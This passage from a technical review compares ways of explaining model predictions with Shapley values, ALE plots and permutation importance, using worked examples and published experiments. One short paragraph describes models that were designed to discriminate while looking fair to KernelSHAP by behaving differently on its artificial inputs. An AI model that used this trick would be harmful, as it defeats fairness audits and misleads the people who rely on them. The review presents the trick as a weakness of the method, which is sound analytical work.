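| x₂ = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The values differ only in the third row. Observing x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ is also 1, but typing a 1 into the second field gives no information about x₁. Averaging over the two orders gives marginal scores of 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional scores are 1/4 each, so the conditional method gives x₂ credit even though the model doesn't use it.

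This is consistent with the null player property, which concerns the value function v, because x₂ changes v under the conditional definition. Users, however, care about whether an input changes f.

Sundararajan and Najmi had already made this objection and found the problem on real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 patients to predict how far diabetes would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten available inputs (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but conditional Shapley values also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They warned that this could mislead fairness checks, because the scores could suggest that a model uses a sensitive input that a company deliberately left out.

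Conditional scores can also move in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, f = 100·x₁ + x₂, and the data consist of three equally common cases: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 while x₁ stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional score of x₂ falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because x₂ = 0 occurs only with x₁ = 1 in these data, so it is good evidence of a high output. The marginal score rises from −0.67 to 0.33, as expected when the model adds x₂.

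### Tests on linear models

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two kinds of score numerically. They used linear models, f(x) = α₀ + Σ αⱼxⱼ, and took the correct score of input j to be

αⱼ · (xⱼ − E[Xⱼ])

that is, its coefficient times its deviation from the mean. They ran three experiments with 1,000 runs each:

- In the first, they drew three inputs from a Gaussian distribution with random correlations. One coefficient was zero and the other two were random.
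- The second had ten inputs, three of them with a coefficient of zero.
- For the third, they took smartphone sensor data on human activities, with 561 features and 10,299 rows. In each run they picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three.

In all three experiments, the marginal scores were closer to the benchmark. They were most precise for the inputs with a coefficient of zero. The results appear as histograms of the errors, without summary statistics.

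However, using this yardstick assumes the view under test. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that for a linear model the marginal Shapley value is exactly the coefficient times the input's deviation from its mean. When input j joins the known inputs, xⱼ replaces its average in the sum and every other term stays the same, so the order in which inputs join makes no difference. The marginal scores in the experiments could therefore differ from the yardstick only through estimation error, such as a background sample whose mean was slightly off. With a coefficient of zero, even that error disappears. The experiments show that the choice between the two methods has visible effects on real data, but they can't show which choice is right. Someone who thinks x₂ deserves credit for the information it carries would reject both the yardstick and the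 marginal method.

A loan experiment by Chen and colleagues has the same weakness. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on a peer-to-peer lending site, ranked each applicant's features by one of the two kinds of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But the log odds in this model are a linear function of the inputs, so the marginal ranking starts with the features whose replacement lowers the log odds most. Chen and colleagues themselves write that the result makes sense for this reason.

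Neither experiment has ended the dispute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values the standard in the field and leaves marginal ones aside.

### A question about the program

Marginal scores suit questions about the program itself. An auditor may ask whether it uses gender, and a developer may ask how a typing error in one field would change the output. The law can also require an answer about the model. US lenders have to notify people whose applications they decline. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that this means identifying the attributes in the model that contributed to the decision. They recommend marginal values where someone has to explain the model, and suggest that conditional values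 may be better for science.

This answer applies only to the program, though. The marginal score for salary does not account for any debt that a real raise would pay off, and it does not show whether the applicant would become more likely to repay. This becomes a problem when a bank gives the scores to a customer who wants to know what to do.

Marginal scores also depend on which of several equally accurate models the analyst happens to have. Take the two inputs that are always equal, and compare three models for the case (1, 1):

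| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| f = x₂ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The three models return the same output for every case that occurs, yet their marginal scores differ. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove more generally that two models can have very different marginal explanations even when their outputs on real data are arbitrarily close or identical. Conditional explanations stay close when those outputs do. This matters to a bank that retrains its model regularly, because the reasons it gives customers could change even when its decisions hardly do. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable SHAP rankings across retrained models in 68% of them.

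A defender of marginal scores can reply that the three models are different functions. If a clerk types (1, 0) by mistake, or if the two inputs stop matching next year, the models will give different outputs, and the marginal scores show this in advance. This reply is convincing for a safety audit, but much less so for a scientist, who wants to learn about the process behind the data and for whom the choice among the three models is an accident of training.

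### Outputs for cases that never occur

The reliance on impossible inputs is a more serious difficulty. To find the marginal value of x₁ = 1, the software averages the outputs for (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the second case never occurs. Training puts no constraint on what a model returns there. Suppose it has learned

f = x₁ + 10·x₁·(1 − x₂)

This model also returns x₁ for every real case, but it returns 11 for (1, 0), which never occurs. That output raises the marginal value of x₁ = 1 from 1 to 6 and changes the scores for (1, 1) from 1/2 and 0 to 3 and −2.5, which makes the second input look strongly harmful.

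The scores are still faithful to the device, which would return 11, but a customer reading them would learn about behaviour that affects nobody.

### What a score leaves open about nearby cases

Even a user who asks only about the program can read too much into a score. A positive score seems to mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero seems to mean that the input makes no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither inference is safe. Their theorem covers all methods with two properties:

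- **Completeness**, another name for efficiency: the scores add up to the gap between this output and the background average.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

The problem appears even in a model with one input. Suppose two lenders estimate the chance of approval from the loan amount alone. An applicant asks for $30,000, and the background data are two past applications, for $10,000 and $50,000.

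| Loan amount | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $25,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| $30,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $35,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $50,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The background average is 0.3 for both models, so any complete method gives the loan amount a score of +0.1 in both. But asking for $5,000 more would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score, and any way the output might respond to input j within a distance δ of the case, a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks, contains a model with both. They construct this model by fixing the response inside that interval and adjusting the function outside it until the average produces the chosen score. This requires some background cases outside the interval. With several inputs, linearity reduces the problem to a single input.

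It follows that a test based only on the scores cannot reliably separate rising models from falling ones. Let its specificity be the lowest probability, over all rising models, that it answers "rising", and let its sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all falling models, that it answers "falling". Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss that ignores the model does equally well, with 0.5 for both. Marginal Shapley values satisfy both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues misread the theorem when they describe it as showing that the two cannot coexist.

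The theorem does not cover conditional values of dependent inputs, because they are not linear in this sense. Linearity would require the unused input in the example with f = x₁ to score zero, and under conditional values it does not. The loan example still counts against both marginal and conditional values, because the two are the same when there is only one input.

The inequality describes the worst case, and real models might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied a simple family, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable background, the score and the slope had different signs in a quarter to a half of the models.

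They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested how well the scores predicted whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

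More recently, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features inside a language model, extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into simpler parts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 at locating an inserted sentiment signal, but only 0.52 and 0.51 at locating deleted signals. The test covered one model and one task, but the result is consistent with the warning against treating a low SHAP score as proof that a feature does nothing.

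All the common methods do recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. For example, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with a probability above 90%, whether a model of limited steepness responds to small changes in ten pixels. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

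The theorem does not invalidate Janzing and colleagues' derivation. Each marginal value is still the correct expected output after an intervention on the typed values, but the Shapley formula combines many of these values into one number per input, measured against an average far from the case being explained. Querying the model directly still treats it as a device but avoids combining the results. With direct queries, the analyst must decide which inputs to type. To see how another year of work would affect the predicted wage of Ana, the 20-year-old with two years' experience, an analyst could enter (20, 3) or (21, 3). The wage model returns $10.50 for the first and $10.70 for the second. Only the second describes Ana a year from now, and the analyst has to know this already because the model does not provide that information.

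## The case for keeping to inputs that occur together

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that explanations should rely only on a model's outputs for inputs on the data manifold, the region of input space where real cases lie. Training does not constrain the model's output for combinations of inputs that never occur.

### One example, two readings

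Conditional Shapley values keep to inputs that occur together by taking the missing inputs from cases that match the known ones, as in Lundberg and Lee's original definition. Sarpong and Commey note that the conditional and marginal value functions are equal only when the inputs are mutually independent.

The model is again f = x₁, which ignores its second input, but both inputs now follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9. When one input equals x, the other averages 0.9x. For the case (1, 1), the value functions are as follows.

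| Known inputs | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Under the conditional definition, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.55. x₂ adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it scores 0.45.

Janzing and colleagues consider the 0.45 a mistake because the program never uses x₂, but Frye and colleagues think it fairly reflects the information the two inputs share. Someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 can already predict an output of 0.9, and learning x₁ then adds little. Frye and colleagues write that conditional scores represent dependence on "the information content of each feature", rather than on the model's algebra.

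The second reading also explains scores that otherwise look odd. For the case (1, −1), the conditional scores are 1.45 and −0.45. The value x₂ = −1 is evidence of a low output, so the score of x₁ has to be higher to compensate.

### Evidence against impossible inputs

The choice matters when someone audits a model for discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records of 49,000 people to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when the entry for sex changed. The retrained network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for more than 98.5% of people. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but the conditional scores were similar for both networks.

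An auditor with only marginal scores might clear the second network, although its decisions are almost the same as the first network's. A defender of those scores could answer that the second network has stopped using the entry for sex and relies on proxies instead. Whether that clears the network depends on whether the auditor objects to the use of sex or to the decisions.

A developer could also exploit the impossible inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes models that Slack and colleagues designed to discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial rows that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations make the models look fair.

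Frye and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 inputs each. In 99% of the cases, all the inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found these cases with 100% accuracy. Since the first five inputs make such a case unusual, Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the highest scores.

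With very little noise, a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong, and at the highest noise level two-thirds were. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The marginal calculation fails here because it creates outliers of its own. When it fills in a case of zeros with values from a case of ones, it breaks the same pattern that a real outlier breaks, and the detector responds. But Frye and colleagues had written the distributions themselves and could sample from them directly, which gave the conditional calculation an advantage it would not have in practice.

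Conditional scores also appeal to scientists because they can describe how informative each input is about the target, as well as about the model's output. This holds when the model predicts as well as its inputs allow, so that f(x) is the true probability of Y = 1 given x. Averaging f over the cases that match x_S then gives the true probability of Y = 1 given x_S alone.

Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data, with a random forest that used ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and used the Shapley formula to divide the gains in accuracy among the answers. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional scores. This finding is about information rather than causation, since an answer about ecstasy can help to predict LSD use even if ecstasy doesn't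 lead anyone to LSD.

### Estimating the averages

The difficulty is that a dataset rarely contains many cases that match. There may be no other applicant with the same income and the same debts. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland, in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept KernelSHAP's regression and replaced the step that assumes independence. They proposed three ways to draw the missing inputs:

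- **Gaussian:** Assume that the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and estimate its means μ and covariances Σ from the training data. Given the known inputs S, the missing ones are also normal, with mean μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S). In the example above, this is 0 + 0.9·(1 − 0) = 0.9.
- **Gaussian copula:** Convert each input to a normal scale according to its rank, draw the missing inputs as before, and convert them back. Each input keeps its own distribution, however skewed, and only the dependence between inputs has to be of the normal type.
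- **Kernel weights:** Take the missing inputs from real rows, and give more weight to rows whose known inputs are close to those of the case. The weight is exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is a distance that allows for the spread and correlation of the known inputs.

Suppose an analyst knows only that a new employee is 36 and needs values for years in work, drawn from the four employees in the wage example. With σ = 0.1, the kernel gives Ben, who is 35, a weight of 0.85 and the other three practically none. With σ = 1, the weights are 1.00 for Ben, 0.73 for Carla, 0.66 for Ana and 0.39 for Dev. The estimate rests on very few people when σ is small and includes people who do not match when σ is large. As σ grows without limit, the method approaches ordinary KernelSHAP.

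Kernel weights worked well when few inputs were known. With more known inputs, close matches become scarce, and the two normal methods did better. Aas and colleagues therefore also combined both kinds of method, using kernel weights when up to three inputs were known and a normal method when more were known.

Frye and colleagues trained neural networks to do the same job. Their first method uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each case into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. A second encoder learns to guess those numbers from the known inputs alone, which allows the system to generate realistic values for the missing ones. Their other method skips the missing inputs altogether. It trains a network g to predict the original model's output from a partly masked case, by minimising the average of

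[ f(x) − g(x_S) ]²

over many cases and subsets S. The best possible prediction is the conditional average, so g learns the value function directly.

Analysts can also use this squared error to compare estimators on real data, where the true scores are unknown. On images of handwritten digits, the error was 0.0448 for marginal sampling, 0.0257 for the autoencoder and 0.0121 for the direct method. On the drug survey, the direct method's error was 0.0441, and the best attainable was 0.0436. The direct method also needed about a tenth as many model runs as the autoencoder. However, analysts have to retrain it for every model, while one autoencoder works for all models that use the same data.

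### From simulations to confidence intervals

Aas and colleagues tested their estimators in 2019 on simulated data, for which they could compute the true conditional values. In each experiment they generated ten training sets of 2,000 cases and explained 100 new predictions from each. With three normally distributed inputs and a linear model, KernelSHAP did well when the inputs were independent, but every alternative beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The hardest setting had ten inputs with skewed, heavy-tailed distributions and a model built from decision trees:

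| Method | Mean absolute error of the scores |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Kernel weights | 0.307 |
| Kernel weights, then copula | 0.236 |
| Kernel weights, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

The best method cut the error by 83%. TreeSHAP hardly improved on KernelSHAP, although its developers had presented it as accounting for some dependence. As in Janzing and colleagues' experiments, the error measure assumes that the view being tested is correct, so KernelSHAP is penalized for estimating a different quantity. The results are still good evidence about which conditional estimator to use.

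Since dependent inputs share credit, Aas and colleagues also suggest adding up the scores within groups of related inputs. In the example with f = x₁, the total is 1 under either definition. But when they grouped the inputs of a real model, which predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, the methods still disagreed. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most according to the combined estimator lowered it most according to KernelSHAP.

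Conditional estimators have since become easier to use. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) describes the 2025 release of shapr as offering a broad range of them. Gnasso also cites xplainfi, a 2026 R package that computes marginal and conditional versions of SAGE, a global importance measure. Neither package provides confidence intervals of established reliability for its conditional importances, and Gnasso appears to be the first to offer such intervals.

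The importance in question is a Shapley value for the whole model, with the value function

V(S) = −E[ ( f(X) − E[f(X) | X_S] )² ]

This measures how well the inputs in S predict the output, with 0 for a perfect prediction. To estimate it, Gnasso fits a Gaussian copula to one part of the data and estimates the squared errors on the rest. Each prediction is an average over simulated cases, so it is noisy, and squaring its error would count the noise as prediction error. Gnasso therefore computes two averages from separate draws and multiplies their errors.

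In simulations with 500 cases and five independent inputs, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the rate fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other, and larger samples did not fix this. The intervals are therefore least reliable for strongly dependent inputs, where the choice between marginal and conditional scores matters most. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the whole group of correlated inputs or using a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data.

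Better statistical methods do not settle which quantity to estimate. In another of Gnasso's simulations, the model ignored an input that had a correlation of 0.8 with one it used. The conditional method and a matching marginal method were each correct about the quantity they estimated, but the first found the ignored input significant in all 60 datasets and the second in only 5% of them.

### Accumulated local effects

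Effect plots can also keep closer to the data. One way is to plot the average output among cases where the input is close to x, but this curve mixes the effects of related inputs. For f = x₁, the curve for x₂ would rise with a slope of 0.9, although the model ignores x₂. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) compares this to omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a regression leaves out a relevant variable.

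Apley's alternative is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot; Apley and Zhu (2020) published the journal version under the same title. It averages small changes in the output:

1. Divide the range of input j into intervals.
2. For each row in an interval, run the model twice, with input j at the upper and at the lower end of the interval and the other inputs as they are.
3. Subtract the second output from the first, and average the differences within the interval.
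4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

As the intervals shrink, the curve approaches

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z ] dz − constant

where the integral runs from the lowest value of the input up to x. At 35 years in work, the plot uses only people who have worked for about that long, whereas a partial dependence plot uses everyone. Because it takes differences, the contribution of age cancels out. With the wage model, the curve for years in work rises by $0.50 a year, the model's own coefficient. Plain averages would rise by $27 between Ana and Dev, of which only $19 comes from years in work.

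Narrower intervals contain fewer people, but wider ones can produce impossible combinations of inputs. An interval from 20 to 40 years in work would include Carla, who is 50, and the program would run her row with 40 years in work, which is impossible at her age. When one input is an exact function of others, as GDP per capita is of GDP and population, changing it even slightly while holding the others fixed produces an impossible combination.

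The overall shape of an ALE plot is also harder to interpret. The left end of the wage curve describes young employees and the right end describes older ones, so if the inputs interact, the whole curve may not describe any one person's career. Each small step also still holds the other inputs fixed. In Loftus and colleagues' simulated world, where parental income raises school funding, the ALE curve for income would therefore fall by 1, just like the partial dependence curve, even though salaries rise by 1.

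### Conditional permutation importance

Analysts can restrict permutation importance in a similar way. In 2008, the statistician Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests that groups rows with similar values of the inputs related to input j, then shuffles input j only within each group. A 60-year-old can then swap work histories only with other people of about 60. The groups come from the points at which the trees split the related inputs. An analyst can also draw new values of input j from a model of its distribution given the other inputs, but must first fit that model.

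The result is the importance of what input j adds to the others. Suppose the target in the example is Y = X₁, so that the model f = x₁ makes no errors. The methods then give the following results:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values at (1, 1) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Slope of the ALE curve | 1 | 0 |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 2 | 0 |
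| Conditional permutation importance (squared error) | 0.38 | 0 |

The three methods that respect the link between the inputs treat shared information differently. Conditional Shapley values divide it between the inputs, while conditional permutation importance credits it to neither. If the two inputs were identical, the conditional permutation importance of x₁ would be zero, even though x₁ is the only input the model uses. That result may suit an analyst who wants to drop a redundant measurement, but it would badly mislead someone who asked which inputs the model uses. The table also shows a flat ALE curve for x₂, so a method can keep to realistic inputs without giving credit to an unused one.

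### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the better kind of Shapley value depends on the analyst's goal. An analyst who wants to explain a particular program should be "true to the model" and use marginal values, while one who wants to learn about the world should be "true to the data" and use conditional values. Their loan experiment was meant to illustrate the first case. Their example of the second came from cancer biology, where researchers train models to find genes that affect how patients respond to a drug.

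Chen and colleagues used real activity measurements for 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one at each position in the list, and both beat a random order.

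A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, including some that matter. Marginal scores give the dropped genes zero, but conditional scores can give them credit. Conditional scores are therefore useful to a biologist choosing genes to test in the laboratory, though they also credit genes that merely vary with one of the 40. Chen and colleagues found that marginal scores also spread the credit when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which tends to keep correlated genes together. A scientist can therefore sometimes get the desired ranking by changing the model instead of the explanation method.

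Their rule is a sensible way to choose between the two scores, but it assumes that a user's question fits only one of them. A rejected applicant may care about both the bank's program and the real links between income and debt.

### Faults on both sides

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22. Marginal values rely on outputs for impossible inputs, while conditional values require a model of how the inputs are related. With d inputs there are 2ᵈ subsets, each with its own conditional distribution, so the 28 features in the mortgage example have about 268 million.

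Users do not have to fit a separate model for each subset of inputs. The Gaussian method uses one covariance matrix for all subsets, and Frye and colleagues' direct method trains a single network to cover them all. For linear models with normally distributed inputs, Chen and colleagues showed how to do the part that takes the most computation once and reuse it for every prediction. But these shortcuts make each explanation depend on a second model, whose errors the user cannot see in the scores. When Gnasso fitted a Gaussian copula to two inputs with a different kind of dependence, the 95% intervals for those inputs contained the true values only 80% and 88% of the time.

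Conditional scores also depend on which inputs the analyst lists, which is a harder problem. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of an input. In the example with f = x₁, adding x₃ as a copy of x₂ changes the scores from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The model and its output are the same, but x₁, the only input the model uses, loses more than a quarter of its credit to inputs that don't affect the output. Asymmetric Shapley values, which add causes before their effects, can avoid this if someone knows that one of the duplicates causes the other.

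The problem also occurs without exact copies. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, but not to the model, it received credit and the importance of the other inputs fell. They consider this useful because it can reveal that a model indirectly relies on a sensitive feature its developers left out. But the auditor has to decide which absent features to include, and that decision changes all the scores.

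Kumar and colleagues doubt that Shapley values suit most explanations, even when inputs are independent and the two definitions agree. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same share of the output. For f = x₁·x₂·x₃ at (10, 1, 1), all three score 10/3, so the scores do not show that the first value is ten times the others. Kumar and colleagues recommend methods designed for specific uses. Chen and colleagues' rule does not fully answer this criticism, because choosing the right value function does not help someone who needs something other than a division of credit.

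Conditional values also reflect association but not causal direction, a limit that better estimation cannot remove. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) compares linear models in which one input causes the other, both share a cause, or each affects the other. The ordinary conditional scores are the same in all three. In the example with f = x₁, the scores are 0.55 and 0.45 whether the correlation of 0.9 arises because x₂ affects x₁ or because x₁ affects x₂. Raising the real x₂ by 1 would raise the output by 0.9 in the first case but would not change it in the second.

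## The case for building in how inputs cause one another

Since a chain and a fork can produce the same data, supporters of a third view want the analyst to say which input causes which. People often know this already. For example, schooling doesn't change anyone's age, and warm weather doesn't change the season.

*Causal Shapley Values*, by Tom Heskes and colleagues, gives the example of a model that predicts bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day, which is low for that month, and 6,241 for the December day, which is high. Marginal Shapley values give almost the same explanation for both days, mainly the temperature. But people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal, and 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Marginal Shapley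 values also give no credit to root causes that act only through other inputs; the paper mentions genetic markers as an example.

### The same data under two graphs

Take a model that returns its second input and ignores the first, f = x₂. Both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the case is (1, 1). The data could have arisen in two ways:

- X₁ causes X₂, with X₂ = 0.8·X₁ + noise. For example, X₁ is the season, X₂ is the temperature, and the model predicts bike rentals from the temperature.
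- X₂ causes X₁, with X₁ = 0.8·X₂ + noise. Here X₂ is the season, X₁ is the temperature, and the model predicts hotel bookings from the season.

If the inputs are normally distributed and the noise has a variance of 0.36, both equations produce the same data, with a correlation of 0.8. The regression slope of X₂ on X₁ is therefore 0.8 in both cases, and E[X₂ | X₁ = 1] = 0.8.

The value function returns 0 when neither input is known and 1 when x₂ is known, with or without x₁. The methods can differ only in the value they assign when x₁ alone is known. Marginal Shapley values use 0, which gives scores of 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Conditional Shapley values use 0.8, so x₁ adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, while x₂ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of 0.4 for x₁ and 0.6 for x₂. Each method gives the same scores in both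 worlds.

### Putting causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but allow unequal weights w for the orders in which the inputs become known:

φⱼ = Σ over all orders π of w(π) · [ v(j and the inputs before it) − v(the inputs before it) ]

Orders that place an effect before its known cause get zero weight, and the others share the weight equally. If X₁ causes X₂, the only order left is x₁ then x₂, so x₁ scores 0.8 and x₂ scores 0.2. If X₂ causes X₁, x₂ comes first and scores 1, and x₁ scores 0.

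Unequal weights give up the symmetry property but keep the other three. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry can hide what an analyst knows. When one input completely determines another, the two carry the same information, and symmetry splits the credit equally between them even if the analyst knows which is the cause. The method doesn't need a full causal graph. An analyst who knows of only one cause can put it first and average over all orders of the rest.

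In a test on census data, they trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before eight other inputs, such as education and marital status, in the causal order. Sex had a fairly small ordinary score but the largest asymmetric score, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn help predict income.

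Some questions about fairness require the opposite order. Frye and colleagues simulated a university that admitted fewer women only because more women applied to its most competitive department, and another where men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. The admission rates were nearly the same, at 62% of men and 38% of women in the first and 64% and 36% in the second. With department placed before gender, the score for gender vanished at the first university but not at the second. This test assumes that nothing hidden affects both department choice and admission. Otherwise, department would be a collider, and gender could receive a score without any discrimination.

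In time series, the timestamps give the order of the inputs. In recordings of brain activity with 178 time steps, the asymmetric scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because later steps added little to detecting a seizure. Ordinary scores spread the credit over the whole recording.

### Letting the other inputs respond

Heskes and colleagues average over all orders and change the value function instead:

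v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here the do-operator applies to the real features, whereas Janzing and colleagues applied it to the values typed into the program, which do not affect one another. Setting the inputs in S therefore changes the inputs they cause, while the others keep their usual distribution. If X₁ causes X₂, setting X₁ to 1 raises the average of X₂ to 0.8, so the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, as under the conditional definition. If X₂ causes X₁, setting X₁ does not change X₂, and the scores are 0 and 1.

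Each contribution also splits into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the output when the input takes its actual value and the inputs not yet known keep their previous distribution. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. In the first world, the 0.4 for x₁ is entirely indirect and the 0.6 for x₂ is entirely direct.

Few analysts can draw a complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues require only a partial order. The user sorts the inputs into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the inputs in each group share a hidden common cause or affect one another. With a hidden common cause, setting x₁ does not change x₂, and the scores in the example are 0 and 1. With mutual influence, as between obesity and sleep apnoea, they are 0.4 and 0.6. Asymmetric scores are 0.4 and 0.6 in both cases, because no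 order is ruled out. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* compares the variants on all four graphs and cites a study of COVID-19 that tried three plausible partial graphs. The *shapr* software package can compute both asymmetric and causal values from a partial order, according to the 2025 paper *shapr*.

The two older definitions, marginal and conditional Shapley values, are special cases of causal Shapley values. If the user puts all inputs in a single group, the causal values equal the marginal ones when the inputs share a hidden common cause, and the conditional ones when the inputs all affect one another. Someone who reads marginal or conditional scores as effects of changing the real features is therefore making a causal assumption, even without drawing a graph.

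For the two days in the bike data, causal Shapley values gave credit to both season and temperature, while asymmetric values gave most of it to season. Heskes and colleagues find the causal version more natural, but they did not test it on users. They also cite research suggesting that people mostly credit the root cause when events happen in sequence, which would favour the asymmetric version.

Their stronger objection to asymmetric values is that adding an arrow with no effect can change them. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs equals 1. Whenever it returns 1, each input scores 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from x₁ to x₂, the causal scores stay the same, but the asymmetric scores become 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂. This happens because x₁ now always comes first, and knowing x₁ alone doesn't help predict the output.

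### Credit on the arrows

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object to dividing one total among inputs that lie on the same causal path. In an example they adapt from Pearl, a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery. Its inputs are the season, rain, a sprinkler and whether the pavement is wet, but it uses only the last two. Changing the season or switching the sprinkler would change the output, yet marginal scores give the season no credit and asymmetric scores give it all the credit. Causal Shapley values credit both the season and the sprinkler, but each gets less because the other is in the graph.

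Shapley flow credits the arrows instead. Each arrow carries the current value of a cause to its effect. At first, all arrows carry values from a background case. The analyst then updates them one at a time, and an arrow's credit is the change in the output when it is updated, averaged over the permitted orders. A single order would not be enough, and neither would cutting one arrow at a time. If the output is 1 whenever either of two inputs is 1, and both are 1, cutting either arrow alone changes nothing, so both would get zero credit.

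In the worked example, let the background case be (0, 0) and treat the noise as a separate source, which supplies the remaining 0.2 of x₂. If X₁ causes X₂, the credits are as follows:

- from x₁ to x₂: 0.8
- from the noise to x₂: 0.2
- from x₂ to the output: 1

An input's importance is the sum of the values on its outgoing arrows, which is 0.8 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. These add up to more than 1 because influence that passes through both inputs is counted for each.

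Any line across the graph that separates the sources from the output crosses arrows whose credits add up to 1. A line just before the model gives the marginal scores, and one just after the sources gives the asymmetric scores. Wang and colleagues therefore see the dispute between these methods as a disagreement about how much of the graph counts as "the model". Their method shows the scores for all such lines at once, but the user has to supply the whole graph and read a diagram instead of a ranked list.

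### Curves that follow the graph

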